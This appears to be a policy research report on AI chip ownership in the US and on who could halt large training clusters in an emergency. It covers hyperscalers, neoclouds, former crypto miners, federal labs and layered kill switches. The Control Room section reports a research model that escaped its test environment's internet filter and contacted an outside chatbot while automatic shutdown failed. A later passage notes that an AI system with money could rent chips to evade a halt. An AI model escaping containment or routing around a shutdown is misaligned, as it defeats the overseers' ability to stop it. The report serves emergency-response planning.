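The next table shows how many US owners are known to have at least one site above a given size. It combines the November figures with Epoch AI's site-by-site table from June.

| Minimum site size (H100e) | Known US owners | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | SpaceXAI, Oracle |
| 750,000 | 5 | Also Amazon, Meta, Microsoft |
| 500,000 | 6 | Also Google |
| 250,000 | 7 or 8 | Also the chip owner at Lake Mariner, and possibly CoreWeave |
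| 100,000 | At least 8 | The same eight |

In mid-June, the same method gave five owners at 500,000 H100e, six at 250,000 and eight at 100,000. Google is the owner added at 500,000.

The seventh owner qualifies through a single site, Lake Mariner in New York State, which grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e on October 31, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The June table lists the cloud company Fluidstack as the owner of the site's chips, but Epoch AI has since renamed the site after Anthropic, which is buying TPUs of its own. The count is the same whichever company owns the chips. CoreWeave clearly qualifies at the 100,000 threshold but is borderline at 250,000, because its site in Denton, Texas, was expected to reach about that size at the end of June, according to the June table.

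Lowering the threshold from 500,000 to 100,000 H100e adds only two known owners. Officials unsure whether clusters become dangerous at 100,000 or 500,000 H100e could therefore prepare for the lower threshold with little extra work, at least for the known owners.

If Epoch AI had overestimated all of these sites by a factor of 1.4, its usual margin of error, the five largest would still have more than 500,000 H100e each. Pryor would drop to 455,000, which would take Google off the list of owners at the 500,000 level, and Lake Mariner would drop to about 209,000. Five owners therefore almost certainly belong on the 500,000 list, and Google probably does.

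Estimates can also change a lot within days. Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on October 28, and to 1,019,000 on November 1. The first change revised existing data, and the second recorded construction progress. In early November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e, about 360,000 less than its estimate at the end of the month. An emergency list from the summer would have had the right names but badly outdated sizes.

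Missing sites are a bigger problem at the lower thresholds. Epoch AI gave priority to the largest data centers and thinks few of the bigger ones remain to be found. A seventh company with a US site of 500,000 H100e is possible but would be a surprise. At 100,000 H100e, the eight known owners are a minimum.

The June table also lists no chip owner for five US sites: QTS Cedar Rapids, STACK Infrastructure NVA02, Stream Phoenix, Vantage TX1 and EdgeCore Mesa. The companies in these site names mostly build and run data centers for others. Three of the five sites were already running in June, with between 39,000 and 61,000 H100e each. Cedar Rapids is by far the largest project, with more than 2 million H100e planned. Since October 30, Epoch AI has guessed that Meta will own the chips there, but it labels this speculative. If the guess is right, the site will not add a new owner to the list.

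A list based on both kinds of data would include a ninth owner, Tesla, which uses its chips mostly for work on self-driving cars.

### What would keep running if only the hyperscalers stopped?

At the end of 2025, a halt limited to the five hyperscalers would have missed 29 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 5.9 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. If the other owners installed their chips as fast as the hyperscalers did, they had 3.5 to 4.6 million H100e running.

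Epoch AI's data identify the owners of less than half of the 5.9 million:

| Holder | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, through official channels | About 1 million |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 |
| SpaceXAI | About 550,000 |
| Tesla | 120,000 (September) |
| All others | About 3.3 million |

SpaceXAI is the most important company that a halt by the five hyperscalers would miss. Its two Memphis sites now have about 1.75 million H100e, more than three times what the company had at the end of 2025. If the hyperscalers shut down every chip they own, the largest known AI data center in the world would still be running at SpaceXAI. Anthropic could also keep using SpaceXAI's chips, since it rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. An emergency call list therefore needs at least six companies.

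The 3.3 million H100e in the last row belong to a mixture of owners. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave probably have the most. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also mentions businesses that buy their own chips to keep control of their data, scientific institutions, and projects that foreign governments support to build AI capacity in their own countries. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", though companies own most of their hardware.

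Much of this remainder is probably outside the United States. The unlisted owners have about 25 percent of all Nvidia compute. Sovereign AI made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If sovereign AI accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points, less than half of the unlisted compute is left for US owners. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure covers one year and the compute figure covers several years of chips.

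Smuggled chips reduce the US part further. Epoch AI assumes that the chips smuggled into China did not come from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Most seem to have passed through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia. The smuggled chips are therefore probably among the 3.3 million as well.

Even if all 3.3 million H100e in the remainder had been in the United States, they could have supplied at most 33 owners with 100,000 each, or six with 500,000. Less than half were there, which lowers the first limit to about 16. The true number of large owners in the remainder must have been far lower, because dozens of neoclouds and many ordinary businesses hold some of these chips in much smaller amounts. At the end of 2025, then, probably between eight and twenty US companies had at least 100,000 H100e in total.

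The amount of compute that hyperscalers don't own has grown since then. Tracked sites worldwide had about 13.9 million H100e at the start of September 2026, according to Globaia. Two weeks later, Epoch AI estimated that its site data covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 32 million H100e. If the hyperscalers still owned 71 percent, everyone else had about 9 million. The 9 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Epoch's coverage figure is very uncertain.

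The hyperscalers' share may also have fallen. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Anthropic could become a large owner too. Broadcom aimed to supply it with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e. If Broadcom delivers them all, Anthropic will own more compute than Oracle did at the end of 2025, and a halt by the hyperscalers will not reach those chips.

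### Federal laboratories and the military

The federal government also owns AI chips, but Epoch AI counts it among the unlisted owners and gives no total for it. The best-known case is the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which run traditional scientific computing and AI research on the same machines. AMD designed its MI300A chip mainly for this kind of work.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contains about 44,000 MI300A chips. A contractor runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy, and the machine's main task is to simulate nuclear weapons. At 8-bit precision, an MI300A is almost exactly as fast as an H100, so El Capitan has about 44,000 H100e, which is above a threshold of 30,000 H100e but well below 100,000. A run of 10^26 operations would take it about a month.

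In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a much larger federal system, Solstice, which it will build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. At full size, Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e. Whether it adds an owner to the count depends on whether the chips belong to the department or to Oracle, which is already on the list.

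The armed forces and intelligence agencies publish little about their own AI hardware, so a classified cluster of 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out. With the newest Nvidia chips, it would need about 80 MW of IT power. Its cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites, though analysts might mistake it for a commercial site. The Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, so some military AI work runs on chips already counted above.

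Federal systems add sites where machines must stop but few independent decision-makers. The Department of Energy can direct its laboratories to shut down a computer, and the president can direct the department and the military to do the same. A company that owns 100,000 H100e might refuse a request or challenge an order in court, whereas a national laboratory is unlikely to do either.

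## How many more do smaller AI clouds and former crypto miners add?

Smaller AI clouds and former crypto miners account for two of the eight known chip owners with a US site above 100,000 H100e: CoreWeave, and whichever company owns the chips at Lake Mariner in New York State. Lowering the threshold to 30,000 H100e adds at least two more, Nebius and IREN. Most former miners own few or no AI chips. They lease buildings and power to companies that own the chips, so they mainly add facility operators to the actors a halt must reach.

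### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually starts with a contract in which a customer, such as Microsoft or an AI lab, promises to rent a set amount of computing capacity for several years. The neocloud borrows against that contract, buys the chips, installs them in a building that it often leases, and repays the loan from the rent. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta can pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses generate, but a neocloud depends on outside financing.

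At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill and $46.9 billion of debt, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion this year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is almost three times the revenue it expects.

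Customers increasingly provide some of the money. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now runs an AI cloud, has signed contracts in which customers pay 45 to 55 percent of the chips' cost in advance, according to The Energy Mag.

This business model makes a halt more expensive for a neocloud than for a hyperscaler. In the third quarter, CoreWeave earned about $40 million in revenue a day and owed about $9 million a day in interest. A two-week halt would put about $560 million of revenue at risk, depending on whether its contracts oblige customers to keep paying, and the interest would still be due. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some CoreWeave bonds recently yielded more than 16 percent, a sign that investors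 were already nervous. CoreWeave therefore has a stronger financial reason than Google to delay or to ask for compensation before complying. A government promise to cover such losses, prepared before any emergency, would probably make a refusal less likely.

A few large customers account for most of these companies' business. Microsoft accounts for 47 percent of IREN's $20 billion in contracts and Nvidia for 17 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Microsoft is also the likely user of Nebius's site in New Jersey and the listed user of CoreWeave's Helios site in Texas, so it may be running the work on chips owned by three different companies.

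### How large are they?

CoreWeave is far larger than the rest. Its active power doubled from 850 MW at the end of 2025 to more than 1,700 MW nine months later. According to Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data, one of its newer sites, in Dalton, Georgia, has 28 MW and about 32,000 H100e, or 1,150 H100e per megawatt. If the capacity CoreWeave added in 2026 has similar chips, the company now owns roughly 1.8 million H100e, about twice as many as at the end of 2025.

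The table applies the same ratio to IREN and uses chip counts or site estimates for the others.

| Company | Known size | Date | Largest known US site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Over 1,700 MW, roughly 1.8 million H100e | September 30, 2026 | About 250,000 (Denton, expected by June 30) |
| Fluidstack | Lake Mariner, if it owns the chips | November 2026 | 176,000 to 293,000 |
| IREN | 93 MW, at most about 107,000 H100e | September 30, 2026 | About 58,000 (Childress) |
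| Nebius | 22,500 chips in New Jersey | April 2026 | About 57,000 (Vineland) |
| Crusoe and Lambda | No public total | | None in Epoch AI's June table |

More than 1.3 GW of the 4.6 GW CoreWeave has under contract is outside the United States, but the company has not disclosed how much of that is running. If the same share of its active power is abroad, CoreWeave has about 1.3 million H100e in the United States. In Epoch AI's June table, Helios was due to reach 160,000 H100e by the end of that month, which would make it CoreWeave's second US site above 100,000. Denton, Helios, Dalton and a site in Marble, North Carolina, would together have about 520,000 H100e. That leaves about 800,000 at other US sites, some of which could also exceed 100,000.

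Lake Mariner may be smaller than Epoch AI's figure of 293,000 H100e, which probably assumes that a 168 MW building called CB4 opened in full at the end of October. TeraWulf, the former miner that owns the campus, said in early November that only two of CB4's four data halls had chips installed and powered on (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). If each hall holds a quarter of CB4's chips, the site had about 176,000 H100e then and will pass 250,000 only when all four halls are running, which TeraWulf expects by the end of the year. Lake Mariner is well above 100,000 H100e either way. But if it was below 250,000 in early November and CoreWeave's Denton site was just short of that size, only six companies had a US site that large at the time.

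IREN's capacity rose from 41 to 93 MW in the third quarter, mainly because it delivered Horizon 1 in Childress, Texas. Horizon 1 is the first of four 50 MW blocks for Microsoft. The rest of IREN's capacity includes older chips in Prince George, British Columbia, so its total in the United States is well below 100,000 H100e. A second block at Childress would take that site to about 115,000 H100e and make IREN the ninth known owner at the 100,000 threshold.

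Nebius is based in Amsterdam and has sites in several countries, so Vineland is only part of what it owns. Nscale, another large neocloud, is British, and its only site in Epoch AI's June table is in Portugal.

Lambda is not in that table, and Crusoe appears only in the name of a site whose chips Epoch AI assigns to Microsoft. Lambda could have a site with more than 100,000 H100e that falls just below Epoch AI's power cutoff, but this is unlikely.

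### How steeply size falls

Epoch AI's "at least dozens" of smaller neoclouds is still the best available figure for how many companies rent out AI chips. Most must be very small. If the outside estimate that CoreWeave cites is right, the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe averaged under 57,000 H100e each at the end of 2025, and the rest were smaller.

The 15 were certainly not equal in size. In many industries the second-largest company is about half as big as the largest, the third about a third as big, and so on. If the 15 followed this pattern, the largest had up to 257,000 H100e, the second up to 128,000 and the third up to 86,000. Up to two companies would then have owned more than 100,000 H100e, and up to eight would have owned more than 30,000.

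These companies have grown since then. If they grew as fast as the world's AI compute, which rose about 60 percent by mid-September 2026, four of them now own more than 100,000 H100e and 13 own more than 30,000. These counts are rough because the growth rate is an assumption and some of the chips are in Europe. Even so, to cover every owner with 30,000 H100e, officials would probably need to add closer to a dozen neoclouds than a hundred.

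These are company totals, so the number of neoclouds with a single cluster above 30,000 H100e is lower.

### Why crypto miners moved into AI

Mining bitcoin takes a lot of electricity, so miners spent years buying land and securing grid connections. AI companies now need both, and a new connection can take years. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) describes companies that secured sites for bitcoin and are now trying to turn them into AI capacity. IREN, one of these miners, says it has secured more than 5 GW of power and over 30,000 acres of land.

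Steadier income is another reason to convert. A miner's revenue depends on the bitcoin price, its competitors' computing power and the reward for each block, while an AI tenant signs a lease for 10 or 20 years. The largest companies are already far along in the shift. Core Scientific earned $215.4 million of its $232.9 million third-quarter revenue from leasing space to AI tenants, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). A year earlier, such leases brought in $15 million. At IREN, mining now contributes $28 million of $228 million in revenue.

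Bitcoin mining machines cannot run AI because their chips can only do the calculation that bitcoin requires. A converted site needs new servers and cooling, and usually new buildings. Officials therefore cannot infer a site's AI compute from its old mining capacity, since a company with a 500 MW grid connection may be running no AI chips.

### Landlords and cloud companies

Most converted miners are landlords. They provide a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. At Dalton, for example, Core Scientific rebuilt a mining site for CoreWeave, which owns the 12,750 Nvidia chips inside. IREN instead buys chips and rents out computing capacity, so it is a chip owner like CoreWeave.

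Most miners prefer to be landlords because chips are expensive. TeraWulf spends about $8.9 million per megawatt on its buildings at Lake Mariner. According to Epoch AI's site data, the full cost of an AI data center, including the chips, is about $38 million per megawatt. A landlord therefore needs less than a quarter of the capital, but it earns much less. Core Scientific's leases bring in roughly $1.4 million a year per megawatt, while IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in more than $20 million.

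A miner that becomes a cloud company also takes on more risk, since chips lose value faster than buildings. The main risk for landlords is that an AI lab may not survive to the end of a 20-year lease. TeraWulf has protected itself against this risk at its planned campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, which it has leased to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults after the lease begins, Google must take over the lease or make a payment that reduces TeraWulf's debt.

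The next table lists the main converted miners. Entries dated 2025 come from the companies' announcements that year, and later contracts may have raised the figures. The last column includes capacity that does not exist yet, which should not count toward an emergency list.

| Company | Model | Main AI customers | MW running | MW contracted or being built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Landlord | CoreWeave | 485 (September 30, 2026) | About 590 in total for CoreWeave (2025), plus a second agreement |
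| TeraWulf | Landlord | Fluidstack, G42, Anthropic | 102 (third quarter of 2026) | 336 more at Lake Mariner by March 2027, and the Kentucky campus |
| Galaxy | Landlord | CoreWeave | About 133, if the first phase opened on time in mid-2026 | 526 in total (2025) |
| Applied Digital | Landlord | CoreWeave | 100 (November 2025) | 600 in total (October 2025) |
| Cipher Digital | Landlord | Amazon, Fluidstack | Part of its Black Pearl site (third quarter of 2026) | About 500 in total (November 2025) |
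| Hut 8 | Landlord | Fluidstack | None known | 245 (December 2025) |
| IREN | Cloud company | Microsoft, Nvidia, AI labs | 93 (September 30, 2026) | About 800 under construction |
| Crusoe | Both | Oracle, Microsoft | 824 at Abilene (November 30, 2026) | Abilene expansion for Microsoft, due from 2027 |

Crusoe began by mining bitcoin with waste gas from oil fields and sold its mining business in 2025. It rents out its own chips, but at Abilene it built and runs a facility where Oracle owns the chips. Applied Digital mostly hosted other companies' mining machines.

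Much of the announced capacity is still far from running. Hut 8 (2026) reported in November only that its contracted projects were advancing toward delivery. Cipher had just begun collecting its first AI rent, at Black Pearl, and expected more halls to open there and at Barber Lake through the end of the year. IREN has 0.8 GW under construction, but only 0.3 GW is in the final phase, and several of the campuses are in Canada. It has also postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027 and warned that it could slip to the end of February.

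Core Scientific, Galaxy and Applied Digital supply about 720 MW of CoreWeave's active power, or around 40 percent, if the figures in the table still hold and all of Core Scientific's current billing is for CoreWeave. These three landlords add no chip owners to the count, but each controls the power supply to some of CoreWeave's chips and might be able to shut them down if CoreWeave refused to.

### The count at each threshold

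The smaller companies add few chip owners at any size threshold that matters for training. The table counts companies with at least one US site above each threshold.

| Minimum site size (H100e) | Added chip owners | Converted miners that only house the chips there |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 | 1: Crusoe |
| 250,000 | 0 to 2: possibly CoreWeave and the chip owner at Lake Mariner | 1 to 3: possibly also Core Scientific and TeraWulf |
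| 100,000 | 2: CoreWeave and the chip owner at Lake Mariner | 4 or 5: also Galaxy, and possibly Applied Digital |
| 30,000 | At least 4: also Nebius and IREN | At least 5: also Applied Digital, and possibly Cipher |

Core Scientific is on the list because it owns the Denton site, and Galaxy because it owns Helios. Applied Digital had 100 MW running in North Dakota by late 2025. That would be enough for about 115,000 H100e with the newest chips, but would fall short with older ones.

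The figures for chip owners at 100,000 H100e are fairly reliable, though another neocloud with one large unlisted site could raise the count to three. At 30,000 H100e, the figures are minimums, and the real number of added owners is probably between four and about fifteen. The upper end comes from the size pattern above and includes CoreWeave and IREN.

The landlords count as separate decision-makers only if a halt needs their consent. If CoreWeave agrees to stop its chips, its landlord Core Scientific does not have to do anything. Officials would turn to Core Scientific only if CoreWeave refused or could not be reached, so it is better counted as a backup contact than as a separate decision-maker.

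### Is the tail too small to matter?

Most of these companies hardly matter for a training halt of a few weeks. A developer needs more than 100,000 H100e in one place to complete an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations in two weeks. Among the smaller owners, only CoreWeave and the chip owner at Lake Mariner are known to have that many. Officials could call these two at the same time as the hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, and contact the others over the following days.

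Nebius's Vineland site could complete the same training run in about 25 days if all its chips worked together, and so could Horizon 1. A training halt of a month or more therefore has to cover clusters of 50,000 H100e. A list limited to hyperscalers or to sites above 100,000 H100e would leave these clusters out.

Small owners matter much more if the danger is a model that has already been trained. Vineland's 22,500 chips would fill about 310 cabinet-sized servers, each able to hold a very large model. The 15 neoclouds ranked behind CoreWeave had the equivalent of up to 4,700 such servers at the end of 2025. If a halt stopped only the largest sites, these companies' chips could still run thousands of copies of the model.

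Neoclouds rent chips to outsiders, so a developer who wanted to evade a halt, a thief with stolen weights, or an AI system with access to money could try to become a customer. The provider would normally know who was paying and how many chips they were using, but it might not know which model was running. By contrast, much of the work in a hyperscaler's own clusters is the company's own, and its engineers know what it is.

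The current chip shortage makes it harder to move a large workload in this way. CoreWeave's managers said prices rose about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, and even its older chips cost 30 to 50 percent more than in the spring. IREN signed a contract for H100s at double the price of an earlier one. Providers with sold-out clusters cannot give a new customer tens of thousands of chips overnight, but a few hundred, enough to keep a model running, are much easier to find.

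A company that already rents chips from a neocloud could stop work at its main sites, as ordered, and run the same model on the rented chips without signing a new contract. For a large workload, this seems more likely than a sudden purchase on the open market. Officials could close off much of this route by asking each AI lab and hyperscaler to list all the chips it rents, since a few customers use most of the capacity at the largest neoclouds.

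That would still leave the small customers of small providers. To stop every copy of a model, a halt would have to reach dozens of neoclouds, and for most of them no public source gives the size or location of their clusters. If officials only need to prevent new training for a few weeks, the only companies in this group they have to reach on the first day are CoreWeave and the chip owner at Lake Mariner.

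## Who can stop the machines when building, chips and workload belong to different companies?

When the tenant, the chip owner and the facility operator are separate companies, any one of them can stop the work at a site by refusing to cooperate. Stopping a developer is harder than stopping a site, because a tenant that loses its chips in Texas may be able to continue on chips it rents in Georgia. The effect of one company's refusal depends on how quickly the others can replace what it withholds.

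### Four parties with a switch

Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at several levels, from the hardware and buildings up to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has at least one intervention owner, the party with technical control of the switch, and each allows narrow or broad actions. At the infrastructure level, for example, the owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Broad actions cause more disruption. Blocking access may be enough to stop an attacker who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require owners to coordinate several broad measures at once.

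For a large cluster, four parties matter most. OpenAI has published how fast it can stop its own research jobs. The other times in the table are rough estimates for a well-staffed site.

| Party | What it can do | Likely time after a decision | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | End its own jobs | Under a minute with a central system, possibly hours without one | Nothing beyond the jobs it selects |
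| Chip owner | Cut the tenant's access or shut down servers | Minutes to an hour | Other customers' work on the same servers |
| Facility operator | Cut the power to the halls | Minutes | Everything in those halls, including storage and network equipment |
| Utility | Disconnect the site from the grid | Minutes to hours | Everything at the site without backup power, and possibly neighbors on the same line |

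### How OpenAI stops its own jobs

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the best-documented switch that any tenant has. Control Room is a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops a training job. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. A cache in this permission check can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the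 delay.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. An AI system that sabotaged it would therefore stop its own job.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system triggers the shutdown. On September 20, weeks before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models found a gap in the internet filter of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working automatic shutdown would have removed most of the delay, but not the first 18 minutes.

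Control Room also probably couldn't end a pretraining run, because it acts on requests for model output and pretraining consists mainly of adjusting weights. It couldn't stop a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's software, because the copy's requests wouldn't go through Control Room. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralized system with its own shutdown procedures. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so stopping only the research jobs would have left that half running.

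OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models after the September escape. It planned to resume only after it had validated its fixes and tried harder to break them, according to TechSpot. This is the closest real example of a halt led by a tenant. OpenAI decided alone and did not need Oracle or Microsoft to turn anything off. A long company-wide pause would be expensive. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, and it would probably owe much of that even if the chips were idle, because it rents mostly under long-term contracts.

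A tenant cannot stop every legally running copy of its model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may lack operational control over the chips that run these copies. Microsoft may use up to a quarter as much compute for OpenAI's models as OpenAI uses itself. Cloud companies' services for Anthropic's models made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. Officials would therefore have to call the developer and up to three cloud companies to take a model out of service everywhere.

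### What the chip owner, the operator and the utility can do

The chip owner usually has administrative control of the servers and their network. It can revoke the tenant's login credentials, isolate its machines or turn the servers off remotely. Revoking credentials is the mildest step, but jobs already running may continue, so an owner that wants to be certain has to shut down the servers. Doing so affects nobody else at a campus with one tenant, but in a shared cluster the owner first has to work out which servers the tenant is using.

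Cloud companies' standard terms usually allow them to suspend a customer whose activity threatens security. The contracts for entire campuses are mostly secret and may be stricter. An owner that cuts off a large customer loses rent, and could also owe enormous damages if the cutoff was a mistake. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic might suspect a commercial motive if SpaceXAI cut it off on its own initiative.

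The facility operator controls the electrical equipment between the grid and the chips. Electricity typically passes through a substation, switchgear and a set of batteries before it reaches the servers. To stop the machines, the operator has to open the breakers between the batteries and the servers. If it opened only the breaker on the grid side, the batteries would carry the load while the generators started. The sudden loss of power would destroy any work since the last saved copy, and might damage some hardware. Developers save training runs regularly, so they would usually lose hours of progress at most.

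For the building's operator, contracts are a bigger obstacle than engineering. Its main promise to its tenant is uninterrupted power, and deliberately cutting the power breaks that promise unless the lease or the law excuses it. The operator also knows the least about what the chips are running, so it would have to take someone else's word that there was an emergency.

Of the four, the utility is the least able to stop the chips. Data centers have backup power for grid outages, and their diesel generators often have fuel for a day or more. Some campuses, including Abilene, also have gas turbines. Disconnecting a site from the grid therefore stops the chips only if the operator leaves its generators off, and an operator willing to do that could cut the power itself. Some sites built mainly for training are exceptions because they have little backup power for the chips. At other sites, a grid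 cut would help mainly in a long halt, after the fuel runs out. Whether officials can legally order a utility to disconnect a site is a separate question.

### Abilene: Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI

The Stargate site in Abilene has the clearest division of roles. It stands on a campus that belongs to the energy company Lancium. Baxtel's *Crusoe* reports that Crusoe is developing the site, that Oracle is Crusoe's direct customer, and that OpenAI is Oracle's customer. Other sources support each link:

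- **Crusoe operates the site.** Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) describes it as operating the complex for OpenAI and Oracle.
- **Oracle supplies the chips.** It began delivering racks of Nvidia GB200 chips in June 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. Epoch AI lists Oracle as their owner.
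- **OpenAI is the only listed user.** An owner's shutdown would therefore affect no other known customer.

Investors bring more companies into a project but probably don't add to the number that can stop the machines. The investment research company Sacra reports that one project has $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan, $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl, and a 15-year lease. Lenders can often take over a project if its owner defaults, but that takes far longer than an emergency allows.

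The evidence for these roles is consistent, but it comes from company announcements and news reports. Crusoe is private and publishes no annual reports, and the contracts between the three companies are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Oracle is allowed to cut off OpenAI without notice, or whether Crusoe is allowed to cut the power against Oracle's wishes.

Suppose officials ask for a halt and one of the three companies refuses. If Crusoe refuses, OpenAI can still end its jobs or Oracle can shut down the servers. If Oracle refuses, OpenAI can still end its jobs. Oracle could then in principle rent the idle chips, equivalent to a million H100s, to someone else, but preparing them for a new customer would take time.

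A refusal by OpenAI would be much more serious. Oracle or Crusoe could stop everything at Abilene, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also rents from Microsoft and CoreWeave and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. OpenAI shares Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which has 769,000 H100e. If it had a recent copy of its training run there, it could continue the run after a delay, provided Microsoft allowed it. OpenAI can stop its own work on all of these companies' chips, but if it refuses, Oracle and the other four chip owners must all act.

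A second campus could complicate a power cut at Abilene. Crusoe has begun building a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the one for Oracle, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe nears 5 GW of contracted AI infrastructure capacity*. If the two share a grid connection, disconnecting it would affect both customers. Crusoe could avoid this by cutting power hall by hall.

### Lake Mariner: TeraWulf, Fluidstack and an uncertain chip owner

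Lake Mariner is much smaller than Abilene, but part of the chain of companies behind it is on public record. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that its subsidiary Akela Data leased two buildings, CB3 and CB4, to Fluidstack for ten years. The buildings provide more than 200 MW for computing hardware. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) adds a third lease, which brings the total to more than 360 MW and about $6.7 billion in rent.

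The filing confirms that TeraWulf is the landlord and Fluidstack its tenant, but not that Fluidstack owns the chips. Akela signed two further agreements with companies that TeraWulf calls only "certain providers". The agreements cover property for use in the buildings and allow these providers to remedy a default by Fluidstack or, in some circumstances, take over its leases. Such terms would fit a company that supplies or finances the chips. Anthropic's purchase of its own TPUs makes the owner even harder to identify. An emergency list should therefore mark the chip owner at Lake Mariner as unconfirmed until Fluidstack or TeraWulf names it.

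It is also not entirely clear who operates the facility. The leases include the structures, equipment and fixtures, so Fluidstack may legally control electrical equipment that TeraWulf's staff operate. If so, TeraWulf could still open the breakers, but it would be switching off equipment it had leased to Fluidstack.

Epoch AI lists two users, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. G42 is also a customer of TeraWulf. CB3 was the third computing building at the site, so G42 may be in an older one and have no connection to Fluidstack. In that case, Anthropic and Fluidstack could stop the work in the newer buildings, G42 could stop its own, and only TeraWulf or the utility could affect both.

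Google has agreed to guarantee $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, and TeraWulf gave it the right to buy about 41 million shares at one cent each. If Fluidstack fails to pay or becomes insolvent, Google can either pay a termination fee or pay the overdue rent and become the tenant. The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* reports that the first $600 million of this support took effect when TeraWulf completed CB3 in June 2026.

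None of this lets Google stop the machines today. It could gain that power during a very long halt, if Fluidstack's customers stopped paying and Fluidstack defaulted. A default within two weeks is unlikely, because the rent for all three buildings averages only about $1.8 million a day. If Fluidstack defaulted after several months, officials might have to renew the halt with a new tenant that never agreed to the original one.

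### When one party is enough and when several are needed

The two sites show that the length of a chain is a poor guide to how hard a halt would be. If any one of three companies at a site could stop the work, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing to do so, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If an unwilling tenant could instead move its work among five chip owners, all five would have to agree, and with the same independent 80 percent chance for each, the probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

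A landlord might do nothing until its tenant agreed, for fear of a lawsuit, and the chance of shutting down the site would then be close to 80 percent. Still, the calculation shows that a halt is more likely to succeed when several parties can shut down the same machines, and less likely when the same work can run in several places.

A party's refusal stops the work only until someone replaces what it withheld. Generators can replace grid power within seconds. If the tenant already rents enough chips from another cloud company, it can move the work there within hours or days, though the current chip shortage makes a new contract of that size difficult. Moving thousands of servers out of a building whose landlord has cut the power would take at least weeks. The tenant is the hardest to replace, because it has the code, the staff and usually the only usable copy of the weights.

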